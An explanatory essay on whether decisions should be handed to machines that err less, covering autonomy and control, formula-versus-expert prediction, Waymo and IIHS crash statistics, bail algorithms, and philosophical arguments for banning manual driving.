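# Should decisions be handed to machines that make fewer mistakes? Delegation, human judgement and control

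## What does it mean to hand a decision to a machine?

Delegating a decision to a machine means letting it settle a question that a person would otherwise settle, such as when to brake, which route to take, or whether an applicant gets a loan. People have always delegated decisions to each other, including to accountants, doctors, and friends who know good restaurants. Machines now do some of the same work, and they may make fewer errors than people in certain tasks, with driving as the usual example.

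Suppose a car's owner knows that its software makes fewer mistakes than she does, but she would still rather drive because she wants the decision to be hers. Someone who cares only about crashes will think she should let the software drive, but anyone who cares about people running their own lives will hesitate, perhaps without being able to say exactly why. Part of the difficulty is that "letting the machine decide" covers several different arrangements.

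### One journey, five arrangements

A speedometer shows a driver her speed, and she decides what to make of it.

Then she drifts over the speed limit, and the car advises her. New cars in the European Union have intelligent speed assistance, and the European Commission's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe* lists four forms it can take. Two only warn her, first with a visual signal and then, if she does nothing, with a sound in one form and a vibration in the other. In the third, the accelerator pedal pushes gently back against her foot, and in the fourth, the car slows itself. She can ignore the warnings and override the other two by pressing the pedal a little harder. Intelligent speed assistance can therefore either advise or act, depending on which form the manufacturer chose.

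When a van stops short in front of her, automatic emergency braking acts unless she objects. Under the car regulation of UNECE, the United Nations commission that writes vehicle rules for Europe and many other countries, the system warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if she does not respond. She can take back control at any moment with a conscious action, such as steering or flooring the accelerator. From this point on, doing nothing hands the decision over. Under the matching rule for buses and lorries, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, false alarms and false braking should not be so bad that they encourage drivers to switch the system off, which is a way of objecting to all its later interventions at once.

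For the trip home she takes a driverless taxi, and now the machine drives and she cannot take over. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, puts the driver's seat off-limits and forbids riders to touch the wheel or pedals. If she grabs the wheel anyway, the car comes to a safe stop and alerts support staff, according to InsideEVs' *‘Resisting The Urge’*. Waymo's *In-car features* describes a "Pull over" button that lets her end the ride early. She can also change the destination or add stops at any time, according to a company spokesperson in Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*. But she can't make any of the driving decisions, such as how fast to go, how close to get to other cars or when to brake.

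Finally, suppose the law forbids her to drive at all. The taxi's software makes the same decisions as the day before, and she has the same buttons, but she can no longer choose to drive her own car instead.

Engineers have long drawn up ladders like this. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea machines remotely. ARC grades the risks of AI agents, which are programs that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks of several steps. It borrows five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which sorts agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The taxi rider is closest to the consultant, who can ask for a pause or a change but may be unable to take over the work. A legal requirement doesn't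 fit on this ladder, because every rung describes how one user deals with one agent.

Feng and colleagues also point out that how much an agent does without its user is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Developers can make a highly capable agent consult its user before every action, and they can let a very limited one run calculations in the background all day unsupervised. A low error rate therefore doesn't determine how much a machine does on its own. Software good enough to drive a taxi could, in principle, leave the driving to the owner who prefers to do it herself and warn her only when she was about to make a mistake.

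All such ladders record formal powers, which can differ from how a decision is made in practice. If an assistant offers one recommendation and its user follows it every time without understanding it, the assistant is only formally an adviser. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, grants that this may compromise the rationality of the user's choice, but adds that the user still has some control over the decision to defer.

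### Who decides, and who chose the arrangement

Danaher's remark separates two questions that people often confuse: who makes a particular decision, such as whether a car brakes now, and who decides whether a person or a machine makes such decisions. A woman who books a driverless taxi lets the car make the driving decisions for twenty minutes, but she chose that arrangement when she booked it.

Several parties can help answer the second question at once. Since July 2024, as Driving Vision News reported, EU rules have required speed assistance and automatic emergency braking on new cars, including new units of older models. For speed assistance, the legislature required the device, the manufacturer chose among its four forms, and the driver, who keeps final control of the pedal, decides on each stretch of road whether to follow it.

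The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Second-Order Agency*, distinguishes first-order agency, which is making one's own choices, from second-order agency, which is deciding whether and when to make them. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998), in *Second-Order Decisions*, had earlier catalogued the strategies people use to avoid decisions or make them easier, such as adopting a rule, flipping a coin or asking a wise friend. The strategies differ in when the work is done and who does it. A rule may take a good deal of thought in advance and very little afterwards, while delegation takes little thought in advance and puts the burden on whoever must now decide. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit had friends and government agencies in mind. A friend who is asked to decide too often will eventually complain, but software won't, so delegation to a machine lacks one of the ordinary limits on delegation.

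On Carina Prunkl's account in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI systems*, the woman in the taxi loses nothing of herself merely by delegating. Prunkl gives the example of Sarah, who is unusually busy and asks her friend John to do the grocery shopping, telling him, "Choose what you want." John picks the food, but Sarah has hardly given up her autonomy, because she asked freely and knew what she was asking for. Prunkl applies almost the same reasoning to machines.

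That argument depends heavily on the condition of free, informed consent, as Prunkl recognises. If Sarah could find no time to shop at all, her request may not have been voluntary. Prunkl replies that everyone depends on fire, electricity and other people, and that the issue is whether a given dependence is legitimate and morally defensible. That seems right, but it leaves most of the difficulty unresolved, since people who disagree about driverless cars are likely to disagree about which dependences are defensible.

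The two questions are independent, so all four combinations can occur:

| | The person decides the case | The machine decides the case |
|---|---|---|
| **The person chose the arrangement** | She drives because she likes driving | She books a driverless taxi |
| **Someone else chose it** | Her city forbids driverless taxis, so she has to drive | Her city forbids manual driving, so she has to ride |

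A rule that keeps a tired woman at the wheel for the sake of her own independence also overrides her if she would rather let the car drive. Sunstein calls this "choice-requiring paternalism", in which an institution refuses to accept someone's wish not to choose. People who defend human control sometimes overlook this and write as if making a person decide always respected her.

Statements of principle about delegating decisions to machines tend to be vague about who should choose the arrangement. Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, quotes one of the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a January 2017 conference: "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Prunkl asks which humans should choose under a similar proposal, and observes that the demands on design and government change radically depending on whether the answer is users,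 operators or citizens. A ban on manual driving, for example, violates the Asilomar principle if each traveller must be free to choose, but satisfies it if citizens choose together through a legislature.

Another worry is that people who stop deciding individual cases may eventually lose control over the arrangement for lack of practice. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, an essay critical of Sunstein, describes a person who can always opt out but no longer has the faculties needed to make opting out a real exercise of judgement. If that happens often, someone who delegates every case will in time have only a nominal second-order choice about whether to delegate. Evidence about how skills fade is needed to establish whether it does.

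### Autonomy, control and two kinds of value

Control is the power to determine what happens in a given case, whether or not a person uses it well. For example, a drunk driver has control of the car even though he drives badly.

Autonomy is broader, and means that a person governs their own life by values and reasons they accept as their own. A woman who sells her car because she has come to care about clean air is acting autonomously. Prunkl sets two requirements. The person's beliefs and values must be her own and not the product of manipulation, and she must actually be able to act on them, which takes freedom and meaningful options. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it simply runs without an operator. Tampere University's *What does it mean for AI systems to respect human autonomy?* points out that bees and robot vacuum cleaners also meet that definition. It is clearer to use the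 word only for people.

A person can have control without much autonomy, or the reverse. The taxi rider has no control over the braking but may be living exactly as she thinks best. A courier who drives all day has a lot of control over the braking, but he has less autonomy if he goes where and when an app sends him because he has no other way to pay the rent.

A thing has instrumental value because of what it brings about. Danaher's bank tracks his spending and sends him budgeting advice, which he values because he saves more money. He never enjoyed doing the sums himself. Non-instrumental value, which Danaher calls "intrinsic", is the value a thing has apart from anything it brings about. He sees this value in reading philosophical articles and reflecting on them, so he wants to keep doing both himself.

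His explanation slightly blurs the distinction between thinking and its effects, because the conscious satisfaction of working out a problem for oneself is one of those effects. A stricter claim is that deciding for oneself is worth something even when it gives no pleasure and leads to a worse result. That claim is the controversial one, and the owner who would rather drive may need it. If she values driving only because it gets her to her brother's house, she loses nothing by letting a machine take her there more safely. If she also enjoys driving, that pleasure has to be weighed against the risk, and the machine may still be the better choice.

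### Who bears the result

Some decisions, such as which film to watch or what to cook, affect mainly the person who makes them. Danaher confines his essay to personal uses of this sort and sets aside public and commercial ones, which he thinks raise distinct issues such as bias and procedural fairness. The person who would enjoy a better film is also the one who may want to choose it herself. If she would rather pick a worse film on her own, it is hard to see who has grounds to complain.

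Driving is different because it carries third-party risk, a chance of harm to people who did not choose the activity. A pedestrian never agreed to live with a driver's mistakes. The driver's preference for making her own decisions gives her a reason to keep control, but it isn't obviously a reason for the pedestrian to accept the risk. The same point can count against the machine. The pedestrian didn't agree to share the street with driverless taxis either, and if they drove worse than people, a passenger's free choice to book one wouldn't justify the risk to him.

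Some delegated decisions are about another person. Prunkl mentions automated decisions on loan applications, which can seriously narrow an applicant's options in life. The bank chose to delegate and the applicant did not, so the example of Sarah and John offers no reassurance here. Sarah's consent was enough because the groceries were hers. An applicant may also want things that a low error rate doesn't provide, such as reasons or a hearing.

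A single taxi ride can involve all three kinds of decision. The choice between a scenic route and a quick one matters mainly to the passenger, while the choice of speed puts other people at risk. Waymo also reserves the right to suspend a rider without notice, and a suspension is a decision about another person, whether an employee or a program makes it. Showing that the passenger should pick the route does very little to show who should choose the speed or decide on a suspension.

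### Two aims that usually agree

People want the best available outcome, and they also want humans to control what happens. As long as humans are the best decision-makers available, nobody has to rank these aims. Letting a competent driver drive, for example, keeps a human in control and keeps accidents down, so an argument for one aim is also an argument for the other.

When a machine makes fewer mistakes than a person, keeping human control conflicts with reducing mistakes. Suppose a person gets a certain decision wrong 5 times in 1,000 and a machine gets it wrong twice (the numbers are invented). Leaving the decision with the person then leads to 3 extra mistakes in every 1,000. If *p* is the person's error rate, *m* the machine's, and *h* the average harm of a mistake, and if their mistakes are about equally serious, then keeping control adds an average harm of (*p* − *m*) × *h* per decision.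 When the person is the better decider, this figure is negative and the conflict disappears. When the machine is better, the added harm may be trivial for choosing a film and large for driving a lorry.

Comparing error rates can show how many more mistakes people would make than a machine, but it doesn't settle whether to accept those mistakes. People sometimes knowingly accept a worse outcome to keep a decision in their own hands. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit observe that people often think it important to take responsibility for a decision even when another strategy would produce a better outcome, and that elected officials sometimes refuse to pass responsibility to people who know more, simply because they are the ones the voters elected.

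Saying that a machine makes fewer mistakes also presupposes some agreement about what counts as a mistake. People largely agree about braking, since nobody wants a collision. Conn contrasts letting software choose the route with letting a car choose the destination. The car might detect that its passenger wants to eat, but she usually has a particular restaurant in mind. If she has decided on the noodle place, it is the right destination because she decided on it, so the software can't be more accurate than she is. It might still predict, correctly, that she would enjoy the place next door more. She would then have to give up either the meal she would enjoy more or the choice she made herself, and many people who would gladly let software drive would probably still want to choose where they eat.

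## When do machines decide better than people, and how is that measured?

Researchers compare a person's error rate with a machine's by giving both the same cases and checking their answers against what happened. Psychologists made this comparison with simple formulas long before driverless cars existed, and the formulas usually did at least as well as the experts.

### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert such as a psychiatrist or parole officer studies the person's file, may also interview them, and forms an overall judgement. In statistical prediction, a clerk puts a few facts into a formula whose weights come from past cases, and anyone who uses it gets the same answer. Meehl found about twenty studies that had used both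 methods to predict outcomes such as who would finish a training course or break parole. The formula did at least as well as the expert in nearly all of them.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled more than a hundred such comparisons. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts were clearly better in at most 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate, which still favours the formula because it costs almost nothing to run. Formulas kept their advantage even over experienced experts, and the experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview.

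When machines decide better than people, it is partly because they are more consistent. An expert may judge the same file differently on Monday and Friday because she is tired or has just seen a striking case, and these differences add error because they have nothing to do with the file. Experts also tend to weigh facts badly, for example by letting one vivid conversation outweigh years of school grades.

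The weights in a formula don't have to be very good, though. Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that a formula which weighs every fact equally still tends to predict better than experts, who knew which facts mattered but were bad at combining them. In earlier work with Bernard Corrigan, he had drawn the weights at random, making sure only that each fact counted in the right direction, and these formulas also beat the human judges on average.

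Meehl also described a case in which anyone should drop the formula. Suppose it gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so a person who knows about the injury will predict better. However, Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula identify too many exceptions, so a person's corrections can make the formula's predictions worse.

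Newer systems can account for some "broken leg" facts, the unusual details that a statistical formula leaves out, because a language model can read a doctor's note that nobody has turned into a variable. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested a Microsoft system on 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with a short description, and the system or doctor then asked questions and ordered tests, at a price, before naming the disease. The system, built on OpenAI's o3 model, got 80% right, while experienced British and American doctors averaged 20% and spent more on tests.

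That gap is too large to be due to chance, but the test differed from ordinary practice. The doctors could not look anything up or ask a colleague, as they normally would with a baffling patient. The journal also picks its cases because they are baffling, while most people who see a GP have something ordinary or nothing at all. A system that is very good at diagnosing rare diseases might order too many tests for these patients.

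### Two studies of the same cars

Driving offers a better test because the machines do the real job on public streets, but the comparison is easy to get wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo reported 219 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2025, up from 69 the year before. Those counts don't account for how far the cars drove. Waymo's crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than 6 in 2026, although a federal rule change in June 2025, which let companies stop reporting many trivial bumps, probably explains some of that fall.

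By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. For crashes causing any injury, the reduction is 82%, or about 183 crashes instead of 1,024.

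The human crash rate in this comparison is an estimate. Waymo starts from police crash records and traffic counts for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. It then raises the human injury rate to allow for the injury crashes, about 32%, that people don't report to the police. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile.

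Comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers also depend on the unit counted. When two ordinary cars collide, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the right human figure is crashed vehicles per mile. Nationally, there were 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, compared with 1.9 crashes. Using the crash rate would make robotaxis look much worse than they are.

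*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas. The study was done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. To account for unreported human crashes, the researchers left the human figure unchanged and counted only the driverless-car crashes for which they thought a reasonable person would have called the police. They judged this from the reports that driverless-car companies must file with the federal government. After removing duplicates, car-park scrapes and crashes with a human driving, they had 736 incidents, and they judged only 22% of those serious enough. Sixty-four involved a driverless Waymo.

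On this count Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Driverless miles** | 271 million, to June 2026 | 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| **Human drivers** | Same counties, weighted towards districts where Waymo drives | Whole urban areas, unweighted |
| **Unreported crashes** | Raises the human injury rate | Drops minor Waymo crashes |
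| **Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo** | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| **Injury crashes per million miles, people** | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| **Reduction** | 82% | 81% |

The two reductions are almost the same even though the rates behind them differ more than twofold. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reported that Waymo's earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, which is closer in size to the IIHS sample, found a 79% reduction in injury crashes. Researchers who treated the reporting problem in opposite ways reached roughly the same answer, which is more convincing than either result alone, although they shared some data, including Waymo's own mileage figures.

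The results for single cities are less certain. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions in police-reportable crashes of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. The San Francisco figure may be too low because Waymo's cars stayed mostly within the city, while the human drivers came from the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, where driving is probably easier. Waymo's weighted estimate for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the IIHS figure.

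In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, based on only two crashes in about 555,000 miles. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there, so the early result seems to be due to chance.

Both studies count every crash, whoever caused it. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than people did, but other drivers still run into Waymo's cars. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

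### Counting deaths

Deaths matter most, and they are the hardest thing to measure because they are so rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill fewer people. If deaths come at random at a steady rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is exp(−*rn*). That chance drops to 5% when

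*n* = −ln(0.05) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

Americans were dying on the road at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower, a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance.

Waymo's 271 million miles would therefore have been almost enough if nobody had died. But its cars had been involved in three fatal collisions by late August 2026, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026). In San Francisco in January 2025, a driver crashed into traffic that included a stationary, empty Waymo. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. Later that year, a motorcyclist in Arizona hit an empty Waymo that was slowing to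 turn. In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo does not appear to have been at fault in any of the three collisions.

Each death raises the distance needed to support the same claim. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 after one death, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three, so the distance rises to 435 million, 578 million and 711 million miles. Two of the fatal crashes fall within Waymo's 271 million miles, a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles. That is lower than the national average of 1.09, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 2.7, so on deaths alone Waymo's cars could be far safer than average or more than twice as dangerous.

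Resetting the count to zero because other people caused these crashes would be fair only if blameless drivers were also removed from the human figure. Removing them would lower *r* and raise the required mileage again.

A national average also isn't the ideal comparison for city streets. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, people driving Waymo's distance would have been in about six fatal crashes, and Waymo's cars were in two. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. This is a rough calculation, since Waymo's miles now include Atlanta and a different mix of streets, but the difference is in the same direction as in the injury figures.

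Waymo says its cars haven't driven far enough to support a statistical finding on deaths. It points to other evidence, including a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo's cars also don't speed and have no driver who could be drunk, so it would be surprising if they greatly reduced serious injuries without also reducing deaths, but that is an inference rather than direct proof.

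### What the crash figures leave out

Both studies cover particular streets in a few warm cities with little snow, and both exclude freeways. Matthew Raifman, a Berkeley researcher who tracks robotaxi crashes, told the Los Angeles Times that driverless cars are probably a good deal safer than people in most conditions, but only where they are currently allowed to operate. A new city may have different junctions and more pedestrians, and each software release may change how the cars behave. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, estimated that an insurer setting prices in a city should give that city's own Waymo record between 12% and 46% of the weight, and the rest to experience elsewhere.

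These figures also cover only one company, Waymo. Cruise, the robotaxi firm that General Motors owned, had 41 driverless crashes in the IIHS data that were serious enough to report, but it didn't publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, doesn't publish its mileage either. Until other operators do, the evidence that driverless cars are safer applies only to Waymo's.

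Waymo supplies the mileage and writes the crash reports. Regulators can punish false reports, and outsiders can download the data and check the calculations, so a large cover-up seems unlikely. The wording of the reports is a subtler problem. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to determine from companies' crash descriptions which vehicle had hit the other. Of 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, the model identified only 7. Jang attributes this to the model adopting the companies' framing. Human readers may be better at resisting that framing, but the IIHS researchers worked from the same kind of description.

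Crash counts also miss some harm. In October 2025 a Waymo took a wrong turn onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in a lane. An SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet, according to Understanding AI. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways and any crash in which nothing touches its car, so it would apparently omit this one. Police data on human drivers have a similar gap, but the gap may lower the count more for a machine whose typical mistake is stopping in the wrong place.

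Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. Nearly half of the 64 driverless Waymos in the IIHS sample had nobody inside to be injured. Jang found that injuries occurred in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human ones, but the driverless figure was 44% when the car had passengers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap. They can't explain the whole safety record, because Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is aboard, and 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians.

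The result also depends on which humans the machine is compared with. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. That average is the right comparison for predicting how a city's injuries would change if robotaxis replaced a typical mix of drivers. It is much less useful to a sober, careful driver deciding whether to hand over the wheel, and anyone arguing for a ban on manual driving would need to say which comparison they mean. A direct comparison with sober drivers isn't possible because nobody has good data on how many miles they drive. The nearest substitute is a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, which compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with claims for newer human-driven cars. Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, but the human comparison group could still include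 drunk drivers.

Rates per mile don't show what happens if people travel more. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, robotaxis could drive about 4.6 extra miles for every human-driven mile they replace before total injury crashes rose (0.82 ÷ 0.18). Empty trips between passengers count towards those extra miles. Waymo argues that total travel would have to grow by over 80% to cancel the benefit. That understates its case if robotaxis replaced all human driving, because travel would then have to grow to more than five times its current level. But a robotaxi trip by a passenger who would otherwise have taken the train replaces no human driving, so it only adds crash risk.

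### The 94% claim

Investigators for the US road-safety regulator examined more than 5,000 crashes between 2005 and 2007. For each one they identified the event that made the crash inevitable, such as a car drifting out of its lane, and then chose a single "critical reason" for that event. In 94% of cases the reason was something the driver did or failed to do. Singh, who reported the result in 2015, warned against reading the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. People who promote driverless cars nevertheless often say that human error causes 94% of crashes, and suggest that machines could prevent nearly all of them.

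If a driver takes a badly lit bend too fast and leaves the road, investigators could record her speed as the critical reason, even if better lighting or a barrier would also have saved her. Each crash gets only one critical reason, often the last thing to go wrong, so it will usually be something the driver did. The survey also couldn't count the crashes that drivers avoided, or the new mistakes a machine might make if it were driving.

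In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (2020), Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby of IIHS reanalysed the same crashes and estimated that cars that merely saw better than people and never became drunk or sleepy would prevent about a third of them. To prevent most of the others, the cars would also have to choose safer speeds and manoeuvres, even when their passengers were in a hurry. Waymo's record is much better evidence for driverless cars than the 94% figure, because it measures what the machines actually did.

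### When people disagree about what an error is

People agree that a collision is a failure, and it can be observed whether a person or a machine was driving. For many other decisions, people don't agree on what counts as a failure, and whether the outcome can be observed depends on who decides. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied one such decision, whether a judge should release a defendant before trial or keep him in jail.

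"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" describes an algorithm trained on several hundred thousand New York City bail cases to predict who would fail to appear in court, the risk that state law told judges to consider. In simulations, following the algorithm could cut missed appearances by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without more missed appearances. The judges had released about half of the defendants the algorithm ranked as the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

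Checking the algorithm was difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers could guess from similar defendants who went free, but the judge may have seen something in court that wasn't in the file, such as a supportive family. If so, the people released were safer than their files suggested, and the algorithm would underestimate the risk from those kept in jail.

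They used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, and that defendants reach them more or less by chance. They took the people whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was known, and had the algorithm choose which of them to jail until its jailing rate matched a stricter judge's. It chose better than the stricter judges had. This method avoids guessing how people nobody released would have behaved, but it can't test an algorithm that would free defendants whom even the most lenient judges would jail.

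It was harder to check what judges were trying to achieve. If the only aim is to get people to court, a judge who releases a man likely to miss his hearing has made an error. But she may have made a good decision if she cares more about preventing violence and he isn't violent, or if jailing him would make him lose his job. Kleinberg and colleagues tested some of these possibilities and found that the algorithm could reduce missed appearances, violent crime and racial disparities in jailing at the same time. They couldn't test for aims that the data didn't record, such as keeping a parent at home.

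People would still have to decide how to use the gains from better prediction. New York could have had fewer missed hearings or far fewer people in jail, and a victim, a defendant and a taxpayer might each choose differently.

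## If driverless cars are safer, should manual driving be banned?

Since the mid-2010s, a handful of philosophers and legal scholars have argued for banning manual driving on public roads once driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Most add that the cars would also have to be affordable and easy to get. The safety evidence is now fairly good for one company in a few cities, so it makes sense to ask whether their arguments would succeed if the other conditions were met.

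### The case for a ban

Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, start from third-party risk. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. People may risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to put others at risk without their consent.
2. The public accepts the risk that drivers impose only as far as it is necessary for travel.
3. Once driverless cars offer the same travel at less risk to others, the extra risk of manual driving is unnecessary.
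4. So manual driving becomes wrong, and the law should forbid it.

As evidence for the second premise, Sparrow and Howard cite the strong public support for laws against drunk driving and the growing support for laws against smoking near other people. They call a person who takes the wheel from a safer machine "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". They also say that selling driverless cars would be unethical as long as the cars drive worse than people.

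The second premise doesn't fit current practice very well, as they admit. Governments could reduce deaths by enforcing lower speed limits but mostly choose not to, so the public evidently tolerates a good deal of avoidable risk.

The legal scholar Michael Dorf reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument in a 2016 column for Verdict, a legal commentary site. He thinks a ban would save many lives, and that those lives matter more than anything people would lose by it. He acknowledges that some people drive for fun and that others would be frightened in a driverless car. He counts this fear as a real harm, since the law already lets people who are afraid of flying drive instead, even though driving is more dangerous.

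Dorf then asks whether it is right to decide by weighing costs and benefits. American law lets people skydive and doesn't make everyone buy a Volvo. In general, a product has to be safe enough, not as safe as the best one on sale. He replies that this standard rises over time. Few cars had turn signals before the 1940s, but nobody now thinks manufacturers should be free to leave them out. He adds that much of the benefit of driverless cars would go to people in other vehicles, so in the end he relies on third-party risk too.

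Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, also want to keep manually driven cars out of regular traffic once driverless cars are significantly safer. They reject the idea that ordinary driving is acceptable because its risks are negligible. They use a thought experiment about a hand grenade to argue that these risks do matter and that people don't accept them without getting something in return. In ordinary traffic, what people get in return is presumably that they may drive too. That would be a poor exchange if they could get around just as easily while endangering each other less.

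### The comparison with drunk driving

The most careful version comes from Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*. They assume that driverless cars are as easy to get as ordinary ones, cost about the same, get people where they want to go equally well, and put others at less risk. Then they argue:

1. If two ways of doing something are equally available, about equally effective and about equally costly, and one puts others at a significantly higher risk of death or injury, people must not use the riskier one.
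2. Manual driving puts others at a significantly higher risk than riding in a driverless car.
3. Driverless cars serve the purposes of car travel at least as well.
4. So people who can get a driverless car at a similar cost must not drive themselves.

Their argument doesn't require a large difference in risk. They think an increase of even 5 or 10% would be significant across a large population.

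Bhargava and Berkey support the first premise mainly by analogy with drunk driving. A drunk person has to find another way home, even if it means waiting for hours or paying for a taxi. They think the best explanation is that people must accept modest burdens to avoid endangering others. Someone who could take a driverless car with no extra burden would have even less excuse for driving than the drunk person.

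One objection to a ban is that some people drive for pleasure, and driverless cars don't serve that purpose as well. Bhargava and Berkey treat losing that pleasure as a modest sacrifice, and observe that nobody would excuse a drunk driver because he had enjoyed the drinks. Their conclusion depends on how much driving is worth to the driver, which is a separate dispute. If giving it up is a serious sacrifice for some people, the principle Bhargava and Berkey take from drunk driving doesn't apply to those people.

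A ban on manual driving would also restrict people more than drunk-driving laws do. Someone too drunk to drive at night can drive again the next morning, but a ban would end manual driving on public roads altogether.

Their assumptions are some way from being true. They define driverless cars as ones that can drive in all conditions, while Waymo's taxis work only in certain areas. Sparrow and Howard require only a car that can cope with cities and sealed country roads. Driverless cars also still do very little of the driving. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles, built up over several years, are less than 0.01% of the roughly three trillion miles Americans drive in a single year.

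### The comparison with vaccination

Plenty of wrong acts are legal, so showing that manual driving is wrong doesn't establish that the state should forbid it. Bhargava and Berkey use compulsory vaccination to argue that it should. Someone who refuses a vaccine can infect other people, including babies and sick people who can't be vaccinated. Those people are protected only by herd immunity, which requires nearly everyone else to be vaccinated.

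Driverless cars might work in a similar way, because they can communicate to coordinate their movements, and the benefit grows as more cars can do this. Bhargava and Berkey cite European Commission figures for the United States, on which driverless cars would save 1,100 lives a year if they made up 10% of cars, 9,600 at 50% and 21,700 at 90%. Each percentage point would save about 110 lives a year up to 10%, and about 300 between 50% and 90%. Sparrow and Howard argue that human drivers are also a problem because people will learn that driverless cars always give way, and will start cutting in front of them.

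These are forecasts, and the larger numbers depend on rival manufacturers agreeing on common standards. Coordination between cars can't explain much of Waymo's safety record, since nearly all the cars around its taxis have human drivers.

Bhargava and Berkey think a mandate to use driverless cars would be easier to justify than a vaccine mandate. It doesn't require anyone to accept an injection, and while a vaccine carries small risks of its own, a driverless car only reduces a risk its passengers already faced. The first point seems right, but the second isn't true of everyone. Sparrow and Howard note that a small minority of young or reckless drivers cause most road deaths, so a driverless car could be safer than the average driver and still be more dangerous than most drivers. In that case, a ban on manual driving would make careful drivers less safe for the benefit of others.

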